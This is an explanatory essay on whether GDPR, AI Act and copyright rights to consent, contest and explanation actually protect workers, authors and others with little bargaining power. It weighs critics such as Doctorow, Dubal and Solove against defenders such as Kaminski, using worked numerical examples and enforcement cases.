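# Whether rights-based AI safeguards hold up when the protected party lacks bargaining power

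## Consent, contestation and explanation rights, and what bargaining power means

Many laws on artificial intelligence (AI) and personal data protect people by giving them rights against the organisations that hold their data or make decisions about them. Suppose a warehouse worker's employer installs software that films her station and scores her pace, then asks her to tick "I agree" to the monitoring. The job requires the monitoring, so she can refuse only by giving up the job.

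She exercises a consent right when she ticks the box: something may happen only if she has agreed to it. If the software later marks her as too slow and she loses shifts, she may have a contestation right, which lets her challenge an automated decision and have a person review it. She may also have an explanation right, which entitles her to learn how and why the system reached its result. None of these rights has any effect until she acts. In *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting*, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2014) separated rules that empower the individual in this way from rules that protect her whatever she does, such as a firm's duty to keep data secure. He doubted the empowering rules because many people click "I agree" to any statement a website shows them.

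### Consent and objection

Most of these rights in the European Union are set out in the *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, which has applied since 2018. An organisation that decides why and how to use personal data is called a "controller", and it needs at least one of six legal grounds to use the data. Consent is only one of these. Others include the performance of a contract with the person and legitimate interest, which means the controller's own interest in using the data, so long as the person's interests and rights do not outweigh it.

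Article 4(11) of the GDPR defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of a person's wishes, given through a statement or a clear affirmative action, so silence and pre-ticked boxes do not count. Article 7 requires the controller to prove consent, keep the request separate from other matters and word it plainly. The person may withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it.

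For someone in the warehouse worker's position, the main question is whether consent is "freely given". Article 7(4) gives great weight to whether a contract depends on consent to data use that the contract does not need. Two recitals, which are numbered paragraphs in the law's preamble that guide its interpretation but do not bind as the articles do, go further. Under Recital 42, consent is not free if the person has no genuine choice, or cannot refuse or withdraw "without detriment". Under Recital 43, consent should not serve as a legal ground where there is a clear imbalance between the person and the controller. The recital gives a public authority as its example and does not mention employers.

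The European Data Protection Board brings together the national data protection authorities that enforce the GDPR. In its *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020), the Board said that employees are unlikely to be able to respond freely when their employer asks them to consent to camera monitoring. It concluded that consent cannot and should not be the legal basis for most data processing at work. It allowed exceptions where refusing has no adverse consequences at all. Its example is a film crew shooting in one part of an office, where staff who don't want to be filmed get equivalent desks elsewhere during the shoot.

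On this reading, the warehouse worker's tick is probably worthless as consent, but the employer can keep the cameras on by relying on another ground. One is legitimate interest, which Recital 47 says could exist where a person is "in the service of the controller". She then has no veto, only the weaker right to object under Article 21. She must give grounds relating to her particular situation, and the employer must stop unless it demonstrates compelling grounds that override her interests. (An objection to direct marketing needs no such grounds and always succeeds.) If the employer instead relies on the contract, Article 21 gives her no right to object. That ground covers only processing necessary for the contract, such as using bank details to pay wages, and the Board reads "necessary" strictly.

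Article 21 is an opt-out, a rule that something may happen unless the person objects. Under a consent right, by contrast, a person who does nothing has refused.

Another opt-out that matters for AI is in the EU's 2019 Directive on Copyright in the Digital Single Market. The directive allows text and data mining (the automated analysis of large bodies of text, images or other data) on works to which the miner has lawful access, unless the rightholder has expressly reserved that use. For online material, the reservation must be machine-readable. As the directive is written, the right to opt out belongs to the rightholder, who may be a publisher rather than the person who wrote the work.

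### Contestation and explanation

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing, if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. There are three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions the controller must still offer safeguards, which include at least human intervention, a chance for the person to put her point of view, and a way to contest the decision. (Where a law authorises the decision, that law must contain safeguards of its own.)

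Two features of this design matter for weak parties. First, the word "solely" excludes decisions in which a human takes a real part, so the scope of the protection depends largely on how much the human has to do, a question that has since reached the courts. Second, explicit consent allows fully automated decisions. A worker who ticks a consent box because she has no realistic choice might, if nobody challenges that consent, lose her protection against being judged by software alone.

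The article also gives little detail on procedure. State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The explanation dialogues* that neither the GDPR nor the official guidance on it sets out what contesting a decision should involve, so controllers have a general standard to meet but no list of steps to follow.

Legal scholars have argued for years over whether the GDPR contains a right to explanation. Recital 71 mentions "an explanation of the decision reached", but recitals are not binding, and Article 22 does not include the phrase. Article 15, which is binding, gives a person the right to make an access request for the data that a controller holds on her. For automated decisions covered by Article 22, Article 15(1)(h) also entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the significance and likely consequences of the processing. The controller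 normally has one month to answer and may not charge for the first copy. Pasquale (2025), in *Data Access and AI Explainability*, treats access to data and explanation of its use as two distinct rights, since a person can have every figure in her file and still not know which of them led the lender to refuse her loan.

The EU's AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, includes a right to explanation in its main text. Article 86, available on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk page *Article 86*, covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from certain high-risk AI systems. A person who is significantly affected by such a decision, and who believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision need not be fully automated, so Article 86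 covers cases that Article 22 of the GDPR does not. It does not apply where other EU law already grants the same right. The Act's main obligations for high-risk systems in employment now start only in December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* by the law firm Cuatrecasas (2026).

Explanation and contestation depend on each other. BEUC, the European consumer organisation that campaigned for Article 86, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people who cannot see why a system turned them down for credit or insurance cannot challenge an unfair or mistaken refusal. State and colleagues argue from the law that the right to contest requires some degree of explanation.

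The GDPR provisions may soon change under the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments proposed by the European Commission. Turki (2026) reports in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* that the proposal could let an employer resist an access request on the ground that the worker wants evidence for an employment dispute rather than for data protection. It would also loosen Article 22 so that automation would no longer count as unnecessary merely because a human could have made the decision. The member states settled their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They want to keep the GDPR's existing definition of personal data (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). The European Parliament was still discussing the package in mid-November.

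### Intermediaries and bargaining power

For these rights, employers, online platforms and publishers are all intermediaries, meaning that they stand between a person and the use of AI on that person or her work. The employer chooses the monitoring software. The platform decides whether an algorithm may suspend a driver's account, or whether users' posts go into a training set. The publisher, once it holds the copyright in a book, decides whether an AI developer may license it. The person depends on the intermediary for a wage, an account or a readership, and the intermediary usually drafts the form on which she gives or withholds consent.

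An old hope behind data rights was that people would negotiate with the organizations that hold their data. Pasquale opens with a 1973 report from the US Department of Health, Education and Welfare, which accepted that people might trade some privacy for a benefit but held that both parties "should participate in setting the terms". Whether the weaker party can do so depends on its bargaining power, meaning its ability to get better terms. Bargaining power depends mainly on each side's outside option, which is what it gets without a deal.

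Suppose, using invented numbers, that monitoring is worth €100 a month to the warehouse employer, and the worker would give up €60 a month to avoid it. Her next-best job would leave her €300 a month worse off. If the employer can make her job depend on her consent, refusing costs her €300 a month and agreeing costs her €60. She therefore agrees, and the employer pays her nothing for it. This leaves her in the same position as if the law had never required her consent.

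If a similar warehouse down the road would instead leave her only €40 worse off, she would rather leave than accept the monitoring. To keep her, the employer must drop it or pay her at least an extra €20 a month. The employer's outside option is to replace her. It will let her go if a replacement can start on Monday, but it has a reason to give way if hiring would take months.

A law that bars the employer from penalising a refusal can have a similar effect without a second warehouse. She then loses nothing by refusing, so she can hold out for at least €60, and the employer will pay at most €100. Either they agree on a sum in between, or the monitoring does not happen. She might not keep the whole gain, since the employer could recover the money by holding back her next pay rise.

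The GDPR's "freely given" standard attempts this legal remedy, because it tries to limit what people lose by refusing. In the Board's examples, a bank that raises its fees for customers who will not share payment details for marketing has not obtained free consent. A fashion retailer that goes back to sending a customer general discounts after she withdraws consent to personalised ones has done nothing wrong, since she has lost only an incentive.

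The legal standard and the economic idea treat competitors differently, however. To an economist, a rival's equally good service gives a customer leverage. The Board does not count it. A controller may point to an equivalent service of its own that does not require the extra consent, but not to one that another company offers, because the customer's freedom would then depend on what other firms do. Bargaining power therefore does not make consent valid, since a user with five good alternatives can still give consent that is legally invalid. Valid consent is also poor evidence of bargaining power, because a user with no alternatives can give it if the one available company offers a genuine choice.

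### Four ways a right can fail, and how to tell

Consent fails most directly when, as in the warehouse, the intermediary makes agreement a condition of the job or the service. The GDPR discourages this, but a rule against it helps only if someone enforces it or the intermediary complies voluntarily.

A person can also sign the right over by contract. GDPR consent resists this to some extent because she can withdraw it at any time, but copyright does not. In many countries an author can transfer copyright outright, and elsewhere an exclusive licence has much the same effect. The power to refuse AI training, and the fee for allowing it, can therefore pass to the publisher before anyone has thought about AI. An absorbed right is one whose control or monetary value ends up with the intermediary in this way. Legislators can block the transfer by making a right unwaivable, so that its holder cannot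 sign it away.

Many rights fail because nobody uses them. A rejected applicant may not know that software screened her, and a driver who knows that software was involved may fear the consequences of complaining. Pursuing a claim also takes effort and money, which is one of the main worries about the Digital Omnibus. Turki describes a European Trade Union Institute study warning that workers may have to draft more specific requests, challenge refusals or find a lawyer to get information their employer already has. Disuse does the most damage under an opt-out, where silence counts as permission. It is less serious where someone else can exercise the right, and Pasquale notes that unions, journalists and civil society groups already use access requests this way.

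Finally, an intermediary can honour a right in form only. A human reviewer may look at the contested decision for ten seconds and confirm it, or an explanation may be accurate but useless. Pasquale reports that at least one credit bureau in Europe has invoked trade secrecy to weaken the GDPR's transparency requirements. Even explanations offered in good faith can be inadequate. State and colleagues showed legal experts several standard kinds of computer-generated explanation for a credit decision, and the experts found them hard to understand and lacking in information. The study was small, with nine valid questionnaires and six interviews, and the bank was fictional. Still, an ordinary loan applicant is unlikely to do better than specialists in law and AI.

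Judging whether a right has failed requires comparing the person's position with the right to her position without it, assuming the same employer, platform or publisher and the same alternatives. Her position includes her pay, what the intermediary can do with her data or work, and whether a wrong decision stands. Counts of ticked boxes, appeals or access requests are not enough to judge this, because even a large number of appeals may change nothing. A right can also leave a person worse off, as when a worker reluctantly ticks a box and so gives her employer the explicit consent it needed for fully automated decisions.

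Nobody can observe the same worker with and without the right at the same time. Researchers have to approximate the comparison, for instance by looking at the same people before and after a rule took effect, or at similar people whom the rule does not cover. The comparison is often easier in a lawsuit. If a driver gets his account back because a court applied Article 22, it is fairly clear that he would not have regained it otherwise.

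## The view that new rights pass to the stronger party

Some critics of rights-based protection expect that a right will usually leave a person little better off. They think the intermediary can require the person to sign the right over as part of its terms.

### The lunch-money argument

The novelist and digital-rights campaigner Cory Doctorow and the Australian copyright scholar Rebecca Giblin made this argument about artists in their book *Chokepoint Capitalism*. Doctorow explained it with a story about lunch money in *What is Chokepoint Capitalism?* (2022), on his blog Pluralistic. A parent gives a child $5 for lunch each morning, and bullies at the school door take it. If the parent raises the sum to $10, the child still goes hungry and the bullies get richer. The child stands for a musician or writer, the lunch money for copyright, and the bullies for the few companies she must go through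 to reach an audience.

Doctorow accepts that copyright helps artists in a market with many buyers, where an artist who refuses to hand over a right can take her work elsewhere. But he counts only three big record labels, four studios and a handful of large publishers, and he says they all offer the same bad terms. An artist who holds out for more therefore gets no deal, and each company's standard contract can require artists to hand over the new right. In *Harpercollins wants authors to sign away AI training rights* (2024), he wrote more generally that giving a right to a powerless person "just transfers it to someone more powerful than them".

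His main historical example is sampling, the reuse of a snippet of an old recording in a new song. Early hip-hop musicians sampled without permission, but after a court ruling they began to pay for licences. At first the money helped older Black blues, funk and soul musicians, whom the labels had treated especially badly. The labels then changed their standard contracts to require artists to sign over their sampling rights.

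Doctorow argues that the new right went on to harm musicians. He says labels rarely license samples to musicians without one, so an artist who wants to use samples has to sign a contract that takes her own sampling rights. Songs built from hundreds of samples also became unaffordable. He cites an estimate by Kembrew McLeod and Peter DiCola that the Beastie Boys would have lost $19.8 million on 2.5 million sales of *Paul's Boutique* if they had licensed every sample.

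This history supports a narrower claim than the slogan. The older musicians gained for a while and lost the benefit only when the labels rewrote their contracts. Doctorow gives no figures for the musicians' earnings before or after, so it is unclear how large the gain was or how long it lasted.

Doctorow expects a right to refuse AI training to pass to the stronger party too. He reports that one of the five biggest publishers held up a book because its creator wanted a clause ruling out AI training, which the publisher refused. This is a single anonymous case, but he also points to HarperCollins, which was then asking authors to accept a non-negotiable AI licensing deal. He predicted that publishers would next require authors to sign away the training right.

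In his most recent statement of the argument, *IP can't save you from AI* (2026), Doctorow adds that the US Congress has repeatedly lengthened and widened copyright since 1976, while media companies have grown richer and artists poorer. "Giving us rights did not give us leverage", he writes. The trend fits the theory but does not show that absorption caused it. Doctorow names two other causes, an oversupply of would-be artists and decades of mergers. Artists might also have done even worse under weaker copyright.

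The same post describes workers who lost a right before they could bargain over its use in AI. In August 2026 Spirit Airlines' bankruptcy trustees announced that they had sold the staff's emails, memos and calendar entries to Google for AI training. The writer of an email normally holds its copyright, but Doctorow says the staff's employment agreements gave that copyright to the airline. Google has promised to remove personal information, but he doubts this is possible. He concludes that workers need labour and privacy rights that nobody can buy from them, so despite the slogan, he objects mainly to rights that the holder can trade away.

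### What a weak author gains from a new right

An example shows how much of a new right's value the stronger party can take. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an author and a publisher together gain €10,000 by publishing a book instead of walking away. Economists call this joint gain the surplus. The author has few alternatives and gets only 10% of it, so the publisher pays her an advance (a sum up front) of €1,000, which is all she earns from the book, and keeps €9,000.

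A new law then requires AI companies to get permission before they train on books, and one company will pay €5,000 to use this book. The surplus rises to €15,000. The author's share of the increase depends on the law's other provisions.

If she can sign over the training right to the publisher, they bargain over everything at once. She gets 10% of €15,000, or €1,500. She gains €500 from the right, and the publisher gains €4,500.

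Now suppose the law guarantees her €2,000 of the training money and makes that guarantee unwaivable, but the publisher can still choose the advance. The publisher would like to pay her only the €1,500 that her bargaining power is worth. The guarantee alone exceeds that, so the publisher cuts the advance to zero. She ends up with €2,000, which leaves her only €1,000 better off, even though the law guaranteed her €2,000 of new money.

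If the law, or an agreement between publishers and a writers' union, also sets a minimum advance of €1,000, the publisher can no longer recover the money by lowering the advance. The author gets her €1,000 advance and her €2,000 of training money, €3,000 in total.

| Rule | Author's total | Author's gain from the right | Publisher's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training right | €1,000 | – | €9,000 |
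| Author can sign the right over | €1,500 | €500 | €13,500 |
| €2,000 guaranteed, advance can fall | €2,000 | €1,000 | €13,000 |
| €2,000 guaranteed, minimum advance of €1,000 | €3,000 | €2,000 | €12,000 |

In the lunch-money story the bullies take everything. The publisher could do the same only if the author's share were zero. This can happen if the publisher makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer and knows the lowest sum she would accept, because it can then offer that sum and keep all the new money. The warehouse employer who paid nothing for his worker's consent was in this position. If the author's share is above zero, she gains something even from a right she signs over.

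Doctorow also argues that companies use the rights they collect to gain more power. If the publisher in the example spent its new income on buying competitors, the author's share might fall. She would be worse off than before the law only if her share fell below about 6.7% of €15,000, which is roughly the €1,000 she started with.

The size of the guarantee also matters. If the law had guaranteed only €1,200, the publisher would have added an advance of €300, and she would have received €1,500, the same as from a right she could sign away. As long as the publisher can cut the advance, a guarantee helps her only if it exceeds what she could have bargained for anyway. With the minimum advance, the €1,200 guarantee would have brought her total to €2,200.

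In this example, the publisher gains at least €3,000 under every version of the right, including the one that is best for the author. Its support for a training right would therefore show little about how much of the money authors would get. Doctorow, by contrast, treats media companies' support for stronger copyright as a warning to artists.

Some of the assumptions make absorption look more likely than it may be. The author's share stays at 10% throughout, which is least plausible when publishers compete for her. If two similar publishers want the book, each can raise its offer by up to the €5,000 it can collect from the AI company. The author might then get most of the training money even though she signs the right over. Writers with a large following are most likely to be in this position. Doctorow would reply that the big publishers all offer the same terms, but they could use identical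 AI clauses and still outbid each other on the advance.

A publisher that cuts advances to zero also risks its reputation, and literary agents may send their next books elsewhere. Contracts already in force give writers some protection too. If the publisher paid the advance before the law changed, the writer receives the guaranteed €2,000 on top of it, much as older musicians received sampling money before the labels rewrote their contracts.

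Other assumptions make the guarantee look better than it is. A publisher that must pay every author €3,000 will turn down a book whose total surplus, including training money, is €2,500, and that author gets nothing. The figures also include only money. An author who wants to keep her book out of AI training, whatever she is offered, gets €500 for signing the right over but cannot refuse the training.

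### Why consent is weaker at work

Employers have legal authority over their workers as well as economic leverage. Veena Dubal, a law professor at the University of California, Irvine, argues in *Data Laws at Work* (2025) that EU data law makes a "category error" by overlooking this authority. The law relies on rights such as transparency and consent, which suit consumers who are free to act on them. A customer who dislikes a shop's data policy can complain without risking her income. An employee works under the managerial prerogative, the employer's general power to direct her work within the limits of legislation and collective agreements. Unless her contract provides otherwise, the employer can decide when she uses the bathroom. In most jurisdictions, a worker qualifies for employment protections only if the firm has a high degree of control over how she works.

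Dubal finds that the GDPR and the AI Act rest on the same reasoning about consent, that a worker who knows about a system and stays has accepted it because she could have left. Dubal calls this exit "illusory" for many low-wage workers and expects it to narrow as more workplaces adopt such systems. In the warehouse example, if the similar employer down the road installed the same cameras, the worker's outside option would get worse even though her own contract had not changed.

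Even a worker who understands the system may be unable to use that knowledge, because many systems rate workers against each other. Dubal cites leaked Amazon documents showing that warehouse workers lose their jobs when software places their productivity in the bottom 25%. If everyone learns this and works 10% faster, a quarter of them will still be in the bottom 25%. An explanation is also of limited use if the practice it reveals is lawful. Using software to pay two people differently for the same work does not break employment law, as long as both get the minimum wage and the difference does not disadvantage a legally protected group.

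Dubal's main evidence comes from lawsuits in which Uber and Ola drivers won access to data but could not use it to change how the companies paid or dismissed them. She would ban some practices outright, but she thinks data rights can still help expose pay below the minimum wage. She also reports that Worker Info Exchange, a drivers' organisation, has used access requests to get some individuals' jobs back.

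EU law also makes the error less consistently than the phrase suggests. As Dubal acknowledges, the Platform Work Directive of 2024 recognises that platform workers' consent "cannot be assumed to be freely given", and it bars platforms from processing data about workers' emotional states. The European Data Protection Board had already taken a similar view of employees' consent.

Phoebe Moore, a professor of management at the University of Essex, draws a stronger conclusion in *Workers' right to the subject*: workers "never have the capacity to truly consent at work". She argues that genuine consent requires equal parties, and that a person who needs a wage to live is not her employer's equal. In her view, the GDPR obscures this by putting shoppers, citizens and workers into one category, the "data subject". This makes accepting a punishing pace of work look like the same kind of choice as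 picking a soap from an online advert.

"Never" goes further than the Board's guidance, which allows exceptions where refusing has no adverse consequences for the employee. Moore also draws a doubtful inference from that guidance. She writes that without consent, workers have only five of the GDPR's six legal grounds left to defend themselves with. But those grounds justify the employer's use of data, so ruling out consent gives the employer one fewer. The problem for the worker, as in the warehouse, is that the employer can usually rely on another ground instead.

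Moore, Bloom and Nunes (2026), in *Consent, coercion, colonialism*, extend the argument to everyone who uses digital services. They contend that coercion is overtaking consent online because people who refuse often lose the service altogether. If they are right, consumers and workers differ less than Dubal's argument suggests, and a person's dependence on the particular firm matters more. But their article is a political manifesto and does not measure how often people who refuse are shut out.

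### Rights that are hard to use

If nobody could sign a right away, intermediaries could not take it by contract, which would answer much of Doctorow's complaint. But the American privacy scholar Daniel Solove points out in *The Limitations of Privacy Rights* (2023) that many privacy rights already cannot be waived. People still have to use these rights, and Solove thinks they mostly cannot. He compares relying on them to giving someone "a dagger to fight an entire army".

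Part of the problem is the number of requests a person would have to make. She may have to deal with hundreds or even thousands of organisations, and she would have to repeat her requests because their records keep changing. If she sent one request a year to each of 500 organisations, and each took 20 minutes, she would spend about 167 hours a year on them, or roughly four working weeks.

She would also have to weigh an immediate benefit, such as a useful app, against risks that depend on how firms will later combine and use her data. Solove argues that even experts cannot foresee those uses. Other people's choices also affect her. A relative who shares genetic data reveals part of hers, and a machine-learning system can assess her using patterns in strangers' data.

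Solove therefore thinks rights should be a "supporting actor" and would rely more on duties that organisations must meet whether or not anyone complains. He also worries that rights shift blame onto individuals. On his blog, TeachPrivacy, he criticised a California regulator's advertisement that told people the ball was in their court. In his view, such messages give people a task they are ill-equipped to do and lead others to blame them when they fail.

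These difficulties would remain even if people and firms had equal bargaining power. They also affect employees and consumers differently. An employee may deal with only one employer, so the number of requests burdens her much less than it burdens a consumer, but she has more reason to fear the consequences of making one.

### Compliance on paper

A person who does use her right may find that the firm has designed its procedures mainly to protect itself. In *Working Law* (2016), the sociologist Lauren Edelman studied this in American anti-discrimination law to understand why so much inequality remained in workplaces fifty years after the Civil Rights Act. Waldman (2020) applied Edelman's theory to privacy in *Privacy Law's False Promise*.

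In Edelman's account, Congress banned discrimination at work without defining it, so companies' own lawyers, consultants and compliance staff had to decide what the ban required. They set up training, written policies, complaint procedures and diversity offices, which were easy to document and reduced the risk of losing a lawsuit. Judges then came to accept these structures as evidence that a company obeyed the law, even when it failed to hire or promote minorities. Edelman called this "legal endogeneity", because the organisations that a law is meant to regulate end up shaping what it means.

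Such procedures can count against the worker. In 1998 the US Supreme Court confirmed a defence for employers facing sexual harassment claims. The employer must show that it took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and that the employee unreasonably failed to use the opportunities it provided, such as a complaints procedure. A worker who stayed silent because she distrusted the procedure may therefore lose her case.

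Waldman interviewed engineers, privacy professionals and executives of firms that sell compliance products, and found a similar process under way in privacy law. Vague requirements, such as "privacy by design" (the idea that engineers should consider privacy from the start), left companies to decide what the law meant. Clearer rules often required procedures, and software could produce the records for these whether or not users were any better protected.

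Other research gives a more favourable picture. Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan interviewed chief privacy officers who saw legal rules as a minimum and felt responsible to their customers, though the researchers had picked people known as leaders in the field. Waldman agrees that many privacy staff work hard to protect consumers, and he thinks the trend is reversible. His interviews are good evidence of how companies comply, but they cannot establish whether users have more privacy than they would have had without the law.

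Lawmakers often combine individual rights with internal compliance. Waldman's later article *Privacy, Practice, and Performance* observes that US states with very different politics have settled on this model for new privacy laws. A person under such a law may face both problems, since she has to find time to make a request and the company then handles it through a procedure it designed.

The GDPR sets no procedure for its right to contest automated decisions, so that right looks open to the same treatment. Waldman, drawing on Edelman, gives the example of a company that builds an elaborate internal hearing process for bias complaints and then uses it to reject every one. An employer could do the same to workers who contest an automated dismissal. Courts do not have to accept this, though. Dubal reports that in the Ola case the Amsterdam Court of Appeal insisted on human oversight that was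 more than symbolic.

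## The view that rights protect weak parties when they are enforced

Defenders of individual rights accept much of this criticism. Margot Kaminski, a law professor at the University of Colorado, is one of the most prominent. In *The Case for Data Privacy Rights (Or 'Please, a Little Optimism')* (2022), she calls the objections "valid and extensive" and agrees that rights are not enough by themselves. But she thinks a privacy law made up only of duties set and supervised by a central regulator would have problems that individual rights can help solve. She also doubts that legislators would pass such a law.

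Kaminski and Malgieri (2025), in *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance*, illustrate these problems with Colorado's AI Act. As passed in 2024, the Act gave companies a defence against the state's attorney general if they followed a risk framework from the US standards agency. The framework suggests consulting affected communities but does not require it. A company could therefore hear a neighbourhood's objection to its system and carry on, and the public and lawmakers might never learn of the objection.

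Legal protections can be enforced without individual rights. A regulator can enforce a duty, and a law can let anyone sue over a breach. Individual rights add a second enforcer, who can act when the regulator lacks the money or the will. Solove could accept this, since he would keep rights in a supporting role. *Privacy's Rights Trap* is more critical of rights, arguing that they crowd out structural reform and make privacy look like the individual's own responsibility.

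### Being heard and being told why

In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue for an individual right to contest AI decisions. It would supplement audits and other checks of whole systems, which American proposals mainly relied on at the time. They model the right on due process, the principle that a person deserves a fair hearing when an authority takes something important from her. An audit might find that a hiring tool judges 97% of applicants correctly, but an applicant in the other 3% still needs someone to look at her file. Kaminski and Urban's central claim, as quoted by State and colleagues, is that contestation preserves the rule of law by "correcting errors, preventing or changing unjust outcomes" and making decisions more consistent.

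The value of such a right to a weak party depends on its design. Kaminski and Urban distinguish laws that set detailed rules from laws that set a general standard, and laws that guarantee only a procedure from laws that also give the person a substantive right. Under the US Fair Credit Billing Act, one of the laws they study, a cardholder who disputes a charge in time can withhold the disputed amount while the card company investigates, and the company has at most 90 days to finish. She can't negotiate the company's terms, but she doesn't need to, because she keeps the money in the meantime. Article 22 of the GDPR does not suspend an automated decision in this way, so a driver who contests the closure of his account may earn nothing until the platform reviews it.

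In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, makes a moral argument for a right to explanations, based on an interest in "informed self-advocacy". She defines this as the ability to represent one's interests to decision-makers, adjust one's conduct to their rules and hold them to account for mistakes.

Vredenburgh thinks this interest matters most in institutions that are hierarchical and "non-voluntary". An institution is non-voluntary if it controls goods that people can hardly do without, such as jobs or credit, even if nobody is forced to join it. Dubal argues that data rights work badly for employees because they cannot easily leave, while Vredenburgh thinks this inability to leave is part of the reason they are owed an explanation. Both can be right, since a person may have a strong moral claim to something that does her little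 good in practice.

Vredenburgh argues that, to challenge a decision, a person needs to know the rule behind it and the reasons for that rule. To do better next time, the person needs to know what people generally have to do to get the result she wants. Vredenburgh does not ask for a full account of the software. Her example is an Australian system for detecting overpaid welfare benefits, which spread each claimant's income evenly over the year. A fruit picker who earned $13,000 in six months and nothing in the rest of the year would have appeared to earn $500 every fortnight, including the fortnights when she was entitled to benefits. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could correct mistaken debt notices without knowing how the software had handled their own case.

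Other explanations are harder to use. Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder, applied for several low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. His father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination and complained to the federal agency that enforces equal employment law. Vredenburgh doubts that most applicants without a lawyer for a father would have complained. She concludes that people also need free access to experts and advocates, and accepts that an explanation cannot overturn a decision unless there is some way to appeal. In the EU, people can complain to a data protection authority free of charge, but the GDPR does not give them an adviser to work out whether they have grounds for complaint.

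Karlan and Kugelberg argue in *No right to an explanation* that in most cases people have no right to an explanation of a decision. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, count them among critics who think such a right would hold algorithms to a higher standard of transparency than other institutions meet. A partial answer in Vredenburgh's paper is that US lenders already have to give their main reasons for refusing credit. Huang and Grote also identify a practical difficulty. Developers have to show that a system is reliable overall, but a person who contests a single decision has to find the error herself.

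### What a forced signature is worth

Doctorow's argument depends on the signature being legally effective, as it is when an author transfers her copyright. Under the GDPR's "freely given" standard, a signature that an employer forces a worker to give does not count as consent, so the employer should gain nothing from its power to dictate terms.

This is a good answer to Doctorow in principle, but someone has to show that the consent is invalid. Until then the employer can film the worker as if she had freely agreed, and it may have another legal ground for filming her anyway. The answer is also little help to authors, because copyright law has no general rule that cancels a transfer when one side had no real choice.

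### One case for many people

A successful claim can help people who took no part in it. In 2013 Max Schrems, then an Austrian law student, complained about Facebook's transfers of his data to the United States. His complaint led to two judgments by the EU's Court of Justice. The second, *Schrems II* in 2020, struck down an arrangement that thousands of companies used to send personal data across the Atlantic. Ross McKean of the law firm DLA Piper later called the ruling "the top data protection compliance challenge for many organisations", as reported in ITPro's *European data regulators issued €1.1 billion in GDPR fines in 2021*. He thought having to suspend data transfers could cost a company much more than a fine.

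Schrems could not have negotiated different terms with Facebook. His case succeeded because a court had power over the company that he lacked. Kaminski and Malgieri argue more generally that a person who invokes a right also brings in the institutions that back it, such as human rights courts.

However, the case took seven years, and it is hard to say how much users gained. McKean complained that work on data transfers left companies with less time and money for other privacy risks. The transfers continued, and in 2023 the European Commission approved a replacement arrangement after the US government promised tighter limits on surveillance and a new body to review complaints.

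Enforcement succeeded more clearly in the Australian welfare system. In 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt it had calculated by averaging one woman's income was unlawful. The next year it announced refunds for hundreds of thousands of people. A state legal aid service had brought her case, so she did not have to pay for it herself.

That precedent applied to so many people because the same faulty calculation produced all their debts. Other disputes depend on individual facts, so if a court finds that a platform mistook one driver's journeys for fraud, the next driver still has to prove his own innocence. A company that expects to lose can also settle with the claimant before a court makes a ruling that others could rely on.

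Kaminski and Malgieri propose group rights. One representative challenge could oblige a company to redo its decisions about a whole group, and many challenges to the same system could trigger a new risk assessment or even a recall. They add that regulators should not treat a lack of challenges as a sign that a system is fine, because the people it affects may be in too weak a position to object.

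### Rights that few people use

Most people will never bring a claim, but a firm may behave better because it fears the few who do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the warehouse employer has no valid legal ground for monitoring its 200 workers, and that monitoring each one is worth €100 a month to it. Breaking the law then gains it €240,000 a year. If two workers a year complain and each wins €5,000, the employer pays only €10,000 a year, so it keeps the cameras.

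Now suppose that one successful complaint would oblige the employer to pay €5,000 to each of its 200 workers. The bill would be €1 million, so complying would be cheaper if the employer put the chance of such a ruling above 24% a year. A large fine could have the same effect. Deterrence can therefore work even if very few workers complain, but the penalty has to reflect the harm to everyone, or the risk of getting caught has to be high.

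The campaign group noyb, which Schrems helped to found, takes a similar view of fines. Its *Data Protection Day* (2025) reports a survey of data protection professionals in which 67.4% said that a fine against their own company would push its decision-makers towards compliance, and 61.5% said that fines against other organisations would also have an influence. The second figure matters more for deterrence, since it suggests that punishing one firm can protect another firm's users. These are the professionals' opinions, though, and the survey did not check what their companies did after a fine.

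Other evidence from noyb is less encouraging. noyb's *Digital Omnibus reality check* (2026) found that only 16.5% of the access requests noyb sent over eight years received a satisfactory reply, and almost 30% received no reply. Companies that recognised the sender had more reason than usual to fear a lawsuit, yet most still did not answer properly. The group may have concentrated on companies it already suspected, so ordinary requests could fare better. noyb would blame weak enforcement, since by its count only 1.3% of cases before the authorities end in a fine. That explanation would fit the warehouse example, but it also means the right has so far deterred much less than its defenders hoped.

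### Who can bring the case, and who pays

Other organisations can also help enforce a person's rights. Article 80 of the GDPR allows a person to authorise a non-profit body to complain or sue on her behalf, and lets member states allow such bodies to act without anyone's authorisation. This second route matters most to a worker who fears for her job, because her name need not appear. Information obtained under one right can support a claim under a different law. Pasquale mentions consumers who used their data to bring legal challenges over allegedly fraudulent sales of securities.

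The Digital Omnibus would restrict this kind of use by letting companies refuse such requests or, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes, charge for them. In the EDPB's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), the European Data Protection Board and the supervisor of the EU's own institutions oppose including a purpose other than data protection in the definition of abuse. They would look for abusive intent instead, since the GDPR also protects other fundamental rights. On this view, a worker who requests her data to prove that she is owed wages is using the right properly.

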